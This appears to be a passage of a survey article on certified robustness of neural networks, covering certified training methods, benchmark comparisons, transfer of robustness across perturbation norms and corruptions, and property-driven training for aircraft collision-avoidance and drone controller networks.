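Training a network against an attack does not prove anything about the perturbed images that the attack never tried. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) reports an adversarially trained network that kept the right label on 73.26% of CIFAR-10 test images under a strong set of attacks at 2/255. On the first 500 of those images, a complete verifier could certify only 1.2%. The network may well be robust on many of the rest, but the verifier did not prove it.

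### Looser training, better certificates

Most of the progress has come from moving away from tighter bounds, even though IBP has the loosest bounds of the common methods and tighter ones should in theory train better networks. The table lists the main successors to IBP, as Mao and colleagues describe them.

| Method | What it changes in training | Is the training loss still a sound upper bound? |
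|---|---|---|
| CROWN-IBP | Uses intervals for the inner layers, then tighter linear bounds for the final scores | Yes |
| SABR | Runs an attack, then applies IBP only to a small box around the image it finds | No |
| TAPS | Uses IBP for the first part of the network and an attack for the rest | No |
| MTL-IBP | Takes a weighted average of the attack loss and the IBP loss | No |

A fifth method, STAPS, applies TAPS to SABR's smaller box.

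Tighter bounds can work less well than expected in training because they make the loss harder to minimise. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, cite earlier research that attributes this difficulty to discontinuities in the loss, which make it jump as the weights change. Interval bounds are loose but change smoothly, which suits training in many small steps.

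Full IBP training has a different drawback, which is that it limits what the network can learn. The half-width of the box grows with the absolute size of the weights, and the excess builds up from layer to layer. Training can keep the box narrow by making the weights small or leaving many ReLUs off, but both restrict the network. SABR, TAPS and MTL-IBP restrict it less by giving up the guarantee during training, which they can do because a verifier provides the certificate afterwards. Mao and colleagues certified the same CIFAR-10 networks with three verifiers, from the loosest to the complete one, MN-BaB.

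| Training method | Certified by IBP | Certified by CROWN-IBP | Certified by MN-BaB |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 54.22% | 54.57% | 55.99% |
| CROWN-IBP | 49.92% | 54.86% | 57.11% |
| SABR | 12.12% | 44.79% | 63.61% |
| TAPS | 28.22% | 50.14% | 61.27% |
| MTL-IBP | 0.62% | 23.31% | 64.41% |

The network trained with MTL-IBP is nearly impossible to certify with IBP, the bound used in its training loss, yet it has the best score under the complete verifier. The IBP loss had a weight of only 0.01 in that run, but this was enough to make the network manageable for branch and bound. Mao and colleagues estimate that between 1.5% and 3.4% of its ReLUs could switch between on and off within the box, which leaves far fewer cases to split than the size of the network would suggest.

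When Melis and colleagues loosened their own method by reducing the weight on the IBP loss, certified accuracy rose at first and then dropped sharply, while accuracy on unaltered images kept rising. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) also notes that earlier researchers have proved fundamental limits on what interval certificates can achieve, so some of the difficulty may not come from training.

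### A fair comparison of methods

Papers on certified training have often quoted competitors' published scores instead of rerunning their methods, even when the verifiers and time limits differed. Mao and colleagues built CTBENCH to remove these differences. They put the main methods in one library and used the same seven-layer network and the same verifier for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. They also corrected errors in how existing code normalised values inside the network, and tuned the settings of every method, including the old ones.

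The table gives natural accuracy, the share of unaltered images the network labels correctly, followed by certified accuracy. MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits, and its radii are fractions of the full brightness range. TinyImageNet is a collection of small photographs in 200 classes.

| Method | MNIST, 0.1 | MNIST, 0.3 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
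| IBP | 98.87 / 98.26 | 98.54 / 93.80 | 67.49 / 55.99 | 48.51 / 35.28 | 26.77 / 19.82 |
| CROWN-IBP | 98.94 / 98.21 | 98.48 / 93.90 | 67.60 / 57.11 | 48.25 / 32.59 | 28.44 / 22.14 |
| SABR | 99.08 / 98.40 | 98.66 / 93.68 | 77.86 / 63.61 | 52.71 / 35.34 | 30.58 / 20.96 |
| TAPS | 99.16 / 98.52 | 98.56 / 93.95 | 74.44 / 61.27 | 49.96 / 35.25 | 28.64 / 21.58 |
| STAPS | 99.11 / 98.47 | 98.74 / 93.64 | 77.05 / 64.21 | 51.49 / 35.11 | 30.63 / 22.31 |
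| MTL-IBP | 99.18 / 98.37 | 98.74 / 93.90 | 78.82 / 64.41 | 54.28 / 35.41 | 35.97 / 27.73 |

Tuning all methods equally shrank the newer methods' lead, especially at large radii. In published results on MNIST at radius 0.3, IBP failed to certify 8.2% more images than the best newer method. After equal tuning, it failed to certify 2.5% more. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, MTL-IBP's lead over IBP fell from 0.47 points to 0.13. Averaged over three random seeds, certified accuracy was 34.99% for IBP and 35.23% for MTL-IBP, with standard deviations of 0.28 and 0.18 points, so there may be no real difference between them.

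The progress is real at small radii. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, MTL-IBP's published lead over IBP was 10.4 points, of which 8.4 remained.

All of these methods lower ordinary accuracy in exchange for certificates. After standard training, the same network correctly labels 91.27% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 78.82% after MTL-IBP training at 2/255 and 54.28% at 8/255. This tradeoff fits Roth and colleagues' definition of specification overfitting, though researchers in this field routinely report both ordinary and certified accuracy.

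### Settings chosen on the test images

Comparing methods on a single pair of natural and certified accuracies can still be misleading, because each method can trade natural accuracy for certified accuracy. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) instead compares whole *Pareto fronts*, the sets of results that no other result beats on one measure without losing on the other. An automatic search tried 300 combinations of settings for each method on each benchmark, and a complete verifier then checked a selection of the best.

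The older methods performed better than their reputation suggested. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, CROWN-IBP reached 60.94% certified accuracy and 76.33% natural accuracy, compared with 57.11% and 67.60% in CTBENCH. The best MTL-IBP result that Kaulen and colleagues list was 64.54% certified accuracy, so CROWN-IBP's gap to MTL-IBP fell from 7.3 points to 3.6. SABR tended to do best when natural accuracy mattered more, and MTL-IBP when certified accuracy mattered more. At 8/255, every method contributed to the combined front, and Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at large radii has stalled since IBP training began.

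Kaulen and colleagues also found a problem with how researchers commonly choose settings, which is to try many, measure each on the test set and report the best. They followed this practice in their main results so that others could compare them, then repeated the CIFAR-10 search with a fifth of the training images set aside for tuning. At 2/255, tuning on test images gave better results for every method along the whole front, and at 8/255 it nearly always did. Some of the gap could come from having fewer images to train on, but Kaulen and colleagues conclude that earlier evaluations substantially overestimated performance.

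Choosing settings on the test images matters more than training and testing on the same property. It favours settings that happen to suit those images, so the certified share is too high an estimate for new photographs, though no individual certificate becomes false.

Test data can also influence training directly. In one experiment in *BernBRS* (2026), the training rule multiplied the radius by 1.25 after each epoch (a pass through the training data) if the network was certified on at least 80% of the first 2,000 test images, and by 0.8 otherwise. The paper used those networks to demonstrate a different kind of analysis, so their scores matter less. This problem is easy to avoid by choosing settings on held-out training data, as *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (2026) did with a tenth of its training data.

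Two other papers from 2026 report small gains from *distillation*, in which a network learns partly by imitating a "teacher" network, here one trained adversarially. De Palma's method averaged 64.43% certified and 81.59% natural accuracy over six runs on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. Melis and colleagues reached 79.21% natural accuracy and 65.08% certified accuracy, the highest certified figure at that radius in these comparisons. On TinyImageNet, however, their 28.19% is below the 30.67% that Kaulen and colleagues got by tuning MTL-IBP better.

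When Melis and colleagues reran De Palma's method with their own teacher and settings, they got a certified accuracy of 59.80%, almost five points below the published figure. They acknowledge that more tuning might close part of the gap. Differences of a point or less between papers are therefore weak evidence of which method is better. At a radius of 8/255, Melis and colleagues cite a score of 40.39% from SortNet, whose architecture limits how fast its outputs can change. Their own 35.84% was the best for standard ReLU networks, and De Palma suspects that such networks have fundamental limitations at this radius.

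### What a certificate establishes

The scores for MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 divide the 10,000 test images into four groups.

| Result | Share of test images |
|---|---|
| The network mislabels the original photograph | 21.18% |
| The original label is right, but an attack finds a change that breaks it | 11.13% |
| The original label is right, and neither an attack nor a proof succeeds | 3.28% |
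| The verifier proves that every image in the box gets the right label | 64.41% |

For an image in the last row, it makes no difference that the network trained on this property, provided that the verifier's software is correct. The proof covers every image in the box, including those that no attack or training step tried. A refusal benchmark tests only a sample of the requests that matter, so a model that passes could still fail on the others.

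The certified share of 64.41% is an estimate, because the 10,000 photographs are a sample. If they are typical of the ones the network will be given, the standard error is about half a percentage point. A new photograph has no certificate until someone runs the verifier on it, and even then the proof shows only that the network's label is stable. Checking that the label is correct requires the true label, which a user normally doesn't have.

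Different certified training methods tend to fail on the same images. Mao and colleagues found 2,350 CIFAR-10 test images that none of their six methods could certify at 2/255, when independent failures would have produced about 35. Some photographs are evidently hard for all of these methods, so a user whose photographs are mostly of this kind should expect far fewer certificates than the average suggests, whichever method the developer picks.

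A certificate does not cover changes outside its box. Training and testing normally use the same norm and, with a few exceptions, the same radius. For CIFAR-10 tests at 2/255, Mao and colleagues trained SABR and STAPS at 3/255 because it improved the results. The overlap was still complete, because the larger box contains the smaller one, so any network that keeps its label throughout the larger box also keeps it throughout the smaller one. But a proof at 2/255 does not establish that the label holds at 3/255. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) describes a more informative test, which takes a network trained for 8/255, runs the verifier at a range of radii up to 16/255, and records the largest radius it can prove for each image.

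Many ordinary changes to an image fall far outside these boxes. Brightening a photograph by 20 steps out of 255 is barely visible, but it moves every pixel ten times as far as a radius of 2/255 allows. Rotating it by a few degrees can change some pixels by even more. A certificate covers neither case, and the network might handle them well or badly. Calculating the transferred gain therefore requires a score on some other property, such as robustness under a different norm or to the image corruptions that CTBENCH also includes.

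## Does certified robustness to one perturbation extend to others?

Certified robustness to one kind of change to an image always guarantees some robustness to other kinds, but the guarantee is small at the perturbation sizes researchers usually test. Any transfer beyond that has to be measured, and experiments have found anything from none to almost complete transfer, depending on the images, the perturbation radius and the kind of change used in training.

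### How the norms overlap

Besides the l∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value, two other norms are common in robustness research:

- The *l2 norm* is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is the straight-line distance between the two images.
- The *l1 norm* is the sum of the sizes of the changes.

Researchers usually state l2 and l1 radii with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, so 8/255 is about 0.031. On CIFAR-10, common radii are 8/255 for l∞, which defines a box around the image, and 0.5 for l2, which defines a ball. Neither region contains the other. If all 3,072 values in an image change by 8/255, the change stays within the box, but its l2 norm is √3072 × 8/255, or about 1.74, which is more than three times the l2 limit. The ball allows a single value to change by 0.5, about 16 times the l∞ limit.

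For an image with d values, the norms of any change δ satisfy

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √d ‖δ‖∞

The left inequality implies that every change with an l2 norm of up to 0.031 is inside the box, so an l∞ certificate at 8/255 implies an l2 certificate at 0.031, a sixteenth of the usual radius. The right inequality implies that every change with an l∞ norm of up to 0.5/√3072, or about 2.3/255, is inside the ball. An l2 certificate at 0.5 therefore implies an l∞ certificate at about 2.3/255, which covers the smaller standard radius of 2/255 but not 8/255.

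The loss in converting from l2 to l∞ grows with the number of adjustable values. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) gives l2 certificates for a system that must resist l∞-limited attacks. On one dataset, 76.2% of samples are certified at a radius of 0.05, and 69.4% at 0.187, the radius the paper uses to cover the l∞ limit. The larger radius is 0.05 × √14, which fits the conversion formula for 14 adjustable features. With 3,072 values, the same conversion would need an l2 radius of about 2.8. The paper leaves a direct l∞ certificate for its method as an open problem.

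A network can be robust well beyond what its certificate implies. Linear classifiers, which add up weighted pixel values, make it easier to see when this happens. *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) gives their exact certified radii, where m is the margin by which the right label wins and w is the list of weights:

l∞ radius = m / ‖w‖₁  and  l2 radius = m / ‖w‖₂

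If a linear classifier gives k pixel values equal weight and the others none, its l2 radius is √k times its l∞ radius. A classifier with an l∞ radius of exactly 8/255 therefore reaches an l2 radius of 0.5 only if k is at least about 254. Conversely, a classifier with an l2 radius of exactly 0.5 reaches an l∞ radius of 8/255 only if k is at most about 254. Training for l∞ robustness rewards a small ‖w‖₁, which favours relying on few pixels and leaves the classifier more exposed to a large change concentrated on them. Neural networks are not linear, but a similar conflict could arise in them.

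### Networks trained on one norm

There is little evidence on transfer between norms because, as Mao and colleagues note, certified training methods have focused on l∞. Interval bounds suit an l∞ region, which is a box, but an l2 ball becomes a shape that is hard to track as it passes through a network. The simplest fix is to enclose the ball in a box, but for a ball of radius 1 that box would include every possible image.

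Jiang, Cheung and Singh (2024), in *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training*, got round this problem by adapting SABR, which applies interval bounds only to a small box around an attacked image. Their l2 version searches for the attacked image in the l2 direction and then uses a very small box. They trained seven-layer networks on either l∞ or l2, then used the verifier α,β-CROWN to test each network under l∞, l2 and l1. None of the networks trained on l1, so l1 was held out throughout.

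The table gives certified accuracy in per cent. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes.

| Images | Radii (l∞, l2, l1) | Trained on | l∞ | l2 | l1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3, 1.0, 2.0 | l∞ | 92.1 | 69.6 | 38.9 |
| | | l2 | 0.0 | 94.5 | 94.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255, 0.5, 1.0 | l∞ | 36.3 | 6.0 | 3.8 |
| | | l2 | 0.0 | 56.5 | 75.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255, 0.25, 0.5 | l∞ | 60.3 | 67.3 | 75.9 |
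| | | l2 | 5.8 | 71.4 | 81.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2/255, 0.25, 0.5 | l∞ | 26.4 | 16.0 | 18.6 |
| | | l2 | 2.4 | 37.4 | 47.4 |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255, 36/255, 72/255 | l∞ | 19.4 | 19.4 | 12.9 |
| | | l2 | 2.9 | 30.6 | 23.5 |

On CIFAR-10 at the larger radii, training on l2 gives an l2 score of 56.5%, while training on l∞ gives an l2 score of only 6.0%. If ordinary training would score near zero, l∞ training achieves about 11% of the gain from l2 training. At the smaller radii, the l2 scores are 71.4% and 67.3%, so the share is about 94%. On CIFAR-100 at the same smaller radii, the share is only 43%, so the radii alone don't explain the difference.

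A network does not always score best on the norm it trained on. On CIFAR-10 at the smaller radii, the l∞-trained network scored higher on l2 and l1 than on l∞, and the l∞-trained TinyImageNet network scored 19.4% on both l∞ and l2. In both cases, training on l2 gave a higher l2 score than training on l∞ did. The verifier checked only 170 TinyImageNet images, compared with 1,000 from CIFAR-10 and MNIST, so 19.4% represents 33 images, with a standard error of about three percentage points.

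Transfer from l2 to l∞ was close to zero everywhere. Certified accuracy may exaggerate this failure, because a network can be robust in ways that the verifier cannot prove, as happens with adversarially trained networks. The zero on CIFAR-10 also applies only to a radius of 8/255. By the inequality above, the 56.5% of images with an l2 certificate at 0.5 also have an l∞ certificate at 2.3/255.

In a separate test, Jiang and colleagues checked whether attacks tend to fall in the region the two norms share. They attacked an ordinarily trained MNIST network 9,984 times under each norm, with limits of 0.1 for l∞ and 0.5 for l2. All of the l∞ attacks fell outside the l2 ball, and 98.95% of the l2 attacks fell outside the l∞ box. A network that was safe only in the shared region would therefore be unprotected against nearly all of these attacks.

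### Training on both norms

Jiang and colleagues then trained networks on l∞ and l2 together, using a family of methods they call CURE:

- *Joint* adds the two losses, with equal weight in the main experiments.
- *Max* uses whichever loss is higher.
- *Random* applies one loss to half of each batch of images and the other loss to the rest.
- *Scratch* starts from Max and adds a term that encourages similar bounds under the two norms. It also keeps the parts of ordinary training updates that point in a similar direction to the certified ones.
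- *Finetune* takes a network already trained on l∞ and briefly trains it on both norms, also encouraging similar bounds.

The table shows results on CIFAR-10 at the larger radii. "All three" is the share of images certified under every norm. The last column is average certified accuracy on geometric changes, which none of the networks trained on.

| Training | Natural | l∞ | l2 | l1 | All three | Geometric |
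|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l∞ only | 51.8 | 36.3 | 6.0 | 3.8 | 3.5 | 28.1 |
| l2 only | 78.6 | 0.0 | 56.5 | 75.8 | 0.0 | 12.2 |
| Joint | 51.3 | 23.9 | 34.0 | 38.6 | 21.4 | 34.9 |
| Max | 51.5 | 33.9 | 19.5 | 21.6 | 16.8 | 32.0 |
| Random | 53.0 | 28.9 | 28.0 | 34.6 | 24.0 | 34.1 |
| Scratch | 49.5 | 34.2 | 28.1 | 32.0 | 26.3 | 32.9 |
| Finetune | 40.2 | 30.2 | 30.8 | 34.8 | 29.3 | – |

The improvement on l2 is expected because these networks trained on it. The improvement on l1 is transfer, but to a norm that seems to behave much like l2 in this test, since training on l2 alone gives 75.8% on l1, far more than any combined method. At the smaller CIFAR-10 radii, training on both norms adds little. The share of images certified under all three norms is 60.3% after l∞ training and 61.2% with Scratch, a difference smaller than the sampling error.

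The geometric tests are further from the training. They cover rotation by up to 10 degrees, a small rotation combined with shearing, and a mixture of slight rotation, scaling, contrast and brightness changes. A different verifier, built for such transformations, produced the certificates. The l∞-trained network averaged 28.1%, and the four tested networks trained on both norms averaged 32.0% to 34.9%. Joint had the highest average, although Scratch and Finetune scored higher on the three norms together.

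With 1,000 images, a score near 30% has a standard error of about 1.5 points, and the published tables don't include the spread across training runs. The gain of up to 6.8 points over l∞ training on CIFAR-10 is therefore fairly convincing, but the ranking of the combined methods is not. The gain almost disappears on MNIST, where the l∞-trained network averaged 63.4% on geometric changes and the combined methods ranged from 61.5% to 64.0%.

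In a *patch attack*, the attacker can replace a small square of the image with anything. A 2 × 2 patch can change 12 values in a colour photograph by their full range, which is far outside the l∞ box. On CIFAR-10, the l∞-trained network had no certified accuracy against these patches, while Random reached 16.0% and Scratch 10.1%. Joint and Max trained on the same two norms but reached only 0.2% and 0.1%, so the choice of norms alone cannot explain the gain. On MNIST, l∞ training already gave 68.9% certified accuracy, and Scratch reached 77.4%.

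Jiang and colleagues suggest that norm-bounded perturbations can approximate many other kinds, so robustness to several norms provides a basis for wider robustness. Robustness to geometric perturbations seems to transfer less well to norm-bounded ones. Three CIFAR-10 networks trained on geometric perturbations had l∞ certified accuracies of 1.6%, 32.2% and 33.2% at 2/255, compared with 61.2% for Scratch. The published comparison gives all three networks identical l2 scores and identical l1 scores, which may be a copying error, so the l∞ scores are safer evidence.

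### Image corruptions

Cameras, weather and file compression also alter images, but with no attacker choosing the worst case. Mao and colleagues tested the CTBENCH networks on MNIST-C, a version of MNIST with 15 corruptions that none of the networks had seen in training. The score is accuracy on the corrupted images divided by accuracy on the originals, and it does not involve certificates.

Certified training did much better than standard training on some corruptions and much worse on others. It helped with a corruption that reduces a digit to its edges, for example, while adversarial training did better on one that adds a stripe. Both failed on brightness changes. Certified training did worse than standard training mostly on corruptions where adversarial training also brought no improvement, so Mao and colleagues suspect that these corruptions conflict with robustness to small changes.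 The methods with the highest certified accuracy did not reliably do best on corruptions, and the training radius made little difference for most corruptions.

Results on a corrupted version of CIFAR-10 were similar. Certified and adversarial training made networks more robust than standard training did to local damage such as blur, noise and pixelation, but less robust to changes in brightness and contrast across the whole image. Mao and colleagues attribute the difference to distance from the original image, which tends to be small for local damage but not for changes in overall brightness.

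Dividing by the original accuracy makes certified training look better on CIFAR-10 than most users would find it. Certified training at 8/255 lowers ordinary accuracy so much that, even if a corruption had no effect on the MTL-IBP network, that network would be more accurate than the standard network only if the standard network lost more than 40% of its accuracy. This matters much less on MNIST, because every network in the comparison classifies at least 98% of the original digits correctly.

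### Unforeseen attacks

In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) built ImageNet-UA, a test with six attacks designed to cause mistakes: l1 changes, elastic warping, fog, snow, changes to an image's JPEG-compressed form, and a textured pattern called Gabor noise. Fog arranged by an attacker is harder to withstand than random fog. Kang and colleagues advised developers not to train on any of the six attacks, so that they would remain held-out properties.

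A network's score for each attack is the sum of its accuracies at six attack strengths, divided by the sum of the best accuracies that adversarially trained networks reached at those strengths, times 100. Dividing this way adjusts for some attacks being harder than others. The table shows how the scores changed as networks trained against stronger l∞ attacks on a 100-class photograph dataset.

| l∞ training limit (steps out of 255) | Accuracy on unaltered images | Score on l∞ | Average score on the six unforeseen attacks |
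|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7 | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 4 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 79.8 | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 74.5 | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 31.8 |

At a limit of 4, the gain is 64.8 points on l∞ and 28.3 on the unforeseen attacks. At 16, the gain on l∞ rises to 81.8 points, but the gain on the unforeseen attacks falls to 23.5. A developer who tested only on l∞ would choose the limit of 16 and get a network that handles unforeseen attacks less well. Part of the decline may reflect the general loss of accuracy, which also affects unaltered images.

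Training on a second norm helped less here than in the later work on certificates. The best l2-trained network averaged 50.7 on the unforeseen attacks. Training on l∞ and l2 together raised this only to 50.9 and took twice as much computation. AugMix, which mixes random alterations of each training image, raised a standard network's average from 13.2 to 23.2 without any adversarial training, a modest gain that involved no loss of ordinary accuracy.

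### Source and target threat models

*Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) provides a theory of when robustness should transfer. A *threat model* specifies which altered versions of each image an attacker may use. The developer trains against a source threat model S, but the attacker uses a target threat model T, which includes everything in S and more.

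Let L_S(f) and L_T(f) be the average worst-case losses of a classifier f under the two threat models, and let L̂_S(f) be the source loss measured on the training images. The gap between the loss a developer sees in training and the loss under the real attack has two parts:

L_T(f) − L̂_S(f) = [L_T(f) − L_S(f)] + [L_S(f) − L̂_S(f)]

The first part is the drop in robustness caused by the new kinds of change. A test that still uses S can't reveal this drop, no matter how many new photographs it includes. The second part is the usual difference between training images and new ones.

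To put a limit on the first part, Dai and colleagues treat the classifier as two stages. A feature extractor h turns an image into a list of numbers, and a final stage turns these numbers into scores. The *variation* of h under T is

V(h, T) = the average over images of the maximum of ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖₂

where x₁ and x₂ are any two versions of the same image that T allows. The bound is then

L_T(f) − L_S(f) ≤ ρσV(h, T)

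Here σ limits how fast the scores change with the features, and ρ limits how fast the loss changes with the scores. For any given image, the worst altered versions under S and T both belong to the larger set T, so their features differ by no more than the variation on that image. The two constants convert this limit on the feature distance into a limit on the difference in loss.

The developer does not know T and so cannot measure V(h, T). Dai and colleagues therefore look for an *expansion function*, which gives an upper bound on the target variation using only the source variation. If S contains only the unaltered image, the source variation is always zero, so in general no such function exists. Dai and colleagues prove that one exists between norms for linear feature extractors with a limit on how unevenly they stretch different directions. For other networks they have only measurements.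 In 315 saved versions of adversarially trained networks for each source norm, the target variation stayed below a linear function of the source variation with a fairly small slope.

The theory suggests penalising the source variation during training. Dai and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10 with networks trained against l∞ attacks at 8/255. The combined target also included stronger l∞ attacks, l2 attacks, recolouring, and small shifts in pixel positions.

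| Training | Unaltered images | Source attack | Source plus l2 | Source plus pixel shifts | Combined target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the penalty | 82.83% | 47.47% | 24.94% | 4.38% | 2.48% |
| With the penalty | 72.91% | 48.84% | 24.38% | 18.62% | 12.59% |

The two networks' accuracy differs by just over a point on the attack they were trained against, but one has five times the other's accuracy on the combined target. Most of that improvement comes from higher accuracy on pixel shifts, and accuracy on l2 attacks does not improve. The penalty also lowers ordinary accuracy by ten points.

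Dai and colleagues acknowledge that their bound can be loose and may poorly predict the loss under unforeseen attacks. The bound is more useful for explaining partial transfer than for certifying it. Certified training also limits how far a network's internal values can move within the source region, so the same reasoning may explain why some of its benefits extend to other perturbations.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

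More recent experiments show that the choice of starting model also affects transfer. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) fine-tuned 40 pretrained image models against l∞ attacks at 4/255, using two training losses, three fine-tuning procedures and six datasets, for a total of 1,440 configurations. It tested them on unaltered images, attacks under all three norms, and 11 common corruptions. Convolutional networks pretrained on large labelled datasets often did best when there was enough computing power for full fine-tuning. When there was less, models already trained against attacks did better. These results compare overall robustness, which includes robustness to the l∞ attack used in training, so they do not show how much of the gain transferred to other perturbations.

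*Generalist++* (2025) combines several separately trained learners into one model. The combined model consistently outperformed models trained with ordinary adversarial training methods on corrupted CIFAR images that were not used to train any of them.

In text classifiers, too, how well robustness transfers depends on the kind of change. Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, trained spam detectors on some ways of disguising a message and held out others. Robustness transferred almost completely to held-out disguises of the same class. It transferred much less to changes in how the text is encoded, such as replacing a letter with one from another alphabet that looks identical to a reader but is a different character to the detector.

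Salman and colleagues tried to reduce this weakness by combining an adversarially trained detector with others that differ in design and in how they split text into pieces. Another detector may catch a disguised message that gets past the first, so the most robust combinations treated a message as spam even if only a minority of the detectors flagged it. These combinations also blocked more genuine messages, so Salman and colleagues recommend different settings for banking codes, where a false alarm does more harm, and for traffic that is mostly marketing.

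## Do networks trained on some safety rules obey other rules?

Transfer between safety rules has been clearest when the training rule implies the test rule. When neither rule implies the other, transfer has ranged from almost none to moderate. Most experiments can't measure transfer because they train and test on the same rules. This is true even in aircraft collision avoidance, where a standard set of ten written rules would make it fairly easy to train on some rules and test on others.

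### Ten rules for avoiding collisions

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It looks up its advice in a table of about two gigabytes, which is too large for many aircraft computers, so researchers trained 45 small neural networks to approximate the table. Each network takes the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds, and scores five advisories: "clear of conflict" (no change needed), weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. There is one network for each combination of the five possible previous advisories and nine values for the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation.

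*Reluplex* (2017), which introduced a verifier for networks of this kind, used ACAS Xu as its case study and supplied the ten safety properties. Leino, Fromherz and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification*, put two of them roughly as follows:

- If the other aircraft is directly ahead and moving towards this one, "clear of conflict" must not be the top advisory.
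- If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, "clear of conflict" must not be the lowest-ranked advisory. This is property 2.

The exact versions set limits on the inputs. Property 2 applies when the two aircraft are at least about 55,948 feet apart, this aircraft flies at 1,145 feet per second or more, and the other flies at 60 feet per second or less.

Neither rule specifies the correct advisory, which the network has to learn from data. A network can therefore choose the right advisory and still break property 2 by ranking "clear of conflict" last. The lower ranks matter because the sensors are imperfect. The system averages the scores over several possible positions of the two aircraft, so an advisory's score can affect the final choice even for a position where it ranks last.

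Leino and colleagues counted 36 of the 45 networks as violating at least one property that applied to them after standard training. Bauer-Marquart, Boetius and colleagues (2021) counted 34 in *SpecRepair*. In their list of violations to repair, 33 networks violate property 2, one of those 33 also violates property 8, and one other network violates property 7.

### Turning a rule into a loss

More data would not necessarily fix this. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that networks cannot learn robustness from data alone, because the rule covers inputs that are not in the data set. *Property-driven training* adds the rule to the training objective. Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning*, handle rules of the form

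for every input x, if P(x) holds, then Q(f(x)) holds

where P describes a situation and Q restricts the network's output f(x). Training and checking then take five steps.

1. Turn P into a box of inputs, with a lower and an upper limit for each number.
2. Turn Q into a penalty that shrinks as the output gets closer to obeying the rule. A *differentiable logic* does this by replacing comparisons and words such as "and" and "or" with arithmetic.
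3. Search the box for an input with a high penalty, using an attack like those in adversarial training.
4. Adjust the network to reduce λ × (ordinary loss) + (1 − λ) × (penalty), where λ sets the balance between accuracy and the rule.
5. Run a verifier on the finished network.

Take the rule that "clear of conflict" must not be the top advisory, with the highest score as the recommendation. At least one other advisory must then score higher. A logic called DL2 replaces "t is at most t′" with the penalty max(0, t − t′), and the penalties for an "or" can be multiplied, since the product is zero as soon as any one of them is zero. If "clear of conflict" scores 5 and the others score 3, 4, 1 and 2, the penalty is 2 × 1 × 4 × 3 = 24. If the second of these rises to 6, its penalty becomes zero and so does the product. (Ties need slightly more care.)

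The search in step 3 can miss the worst input, a problem that certified training avoids with bound propagation.

The verifier in step 5 normally checks the rule from step 2. *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification* (Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues, 2026) describes using a single specification for training and verification as common practice, and its experiments use the same formula and perturbation radius for both.

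A verifier is still much more informative than an attack. On MNIST digits at a radius of 0.2, networks trained with one older logic kept the right label under attack on 94.7% of images. The verifier proved the rule for none of the images it checked and left only 0.4% undecided, so it must have refuted nearly all of them. The likely cause is that this logic's penalty goes flat once an input obeys the rule, which leaves both the attack and training with no slope to follow. The new logic keeps a usable slope everywhere, and the verifier proved the rule for 46.0% of images with it, although the standard deviation was 23.2 points over five random seeds. Ordinary accuracy was 96.1%, compared with 97.6% without the rule.

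### A drone with four rules

The 2025 framework paper tested its method on a controller for a small gliding drone that should follow a straight line down. The controller outputs one number between 0.181 and 0.193, the position of the drone's centre of mass. The researchers wrote four rules and trained a separate network on each. The table shows, for DL2, how often each rule held under attack and how much the controller's ordinary error grew.

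| Rule | Held without rule training | Held after training on it | Ordinary error, relative to no rule training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far above the line, pitch down | 34.38% | 98.44% | 1.8 times |
| Near the line at a suitable angle, give a middling output | 0% | 95.31% | 2.9 times |
| Just above the line, fast and pitching down quickly, pitch up | 0% | 95.31% | 3.4 times |
| Near the line, change the output only slightly for slight changes in input | 0% | 71.88% | 5.1 times |

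Using a fuzzy logic, which grades truth between 0 and 1, raised the last figure to 93.75%, but the error was six times the ordinary error, or about 18% of the controller's output range. On MNIST, a rule limiting how far the outputs may move held under attack for 0.49% of images before training and 92.38% after training with DL2. Accuracy fell from 99.30% to 96.96% with DL2 and to 86.27% with fuzzy logic. The rates at which the rules held were measured by attacking the networks, so they are not proven.

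Each drone network has a score only on its own rule. Testing every network on the other three rules would take twelve more tests and no more training. The results could well show that training on one rule makes a network worse at another. For example, the first rule requires an output of at least 0.187, and the third requires an output of at most 0.187 in neighbouring situations. A network could satisfy the first by pitching down too readily everywhere, which would make it worse at the third.

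### Safety for all 45 aircraft networks

Two methods have produced versions of all 45 ACAS Xu networks that obey the rules each method covers. *Art* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) introduced a training method that adds a "correctness loss" for violations of the rules. ART calculates this loss over whole regions of inputs, so a loss of zero guarantees that the network obeys those rules, but training may never reach zero.

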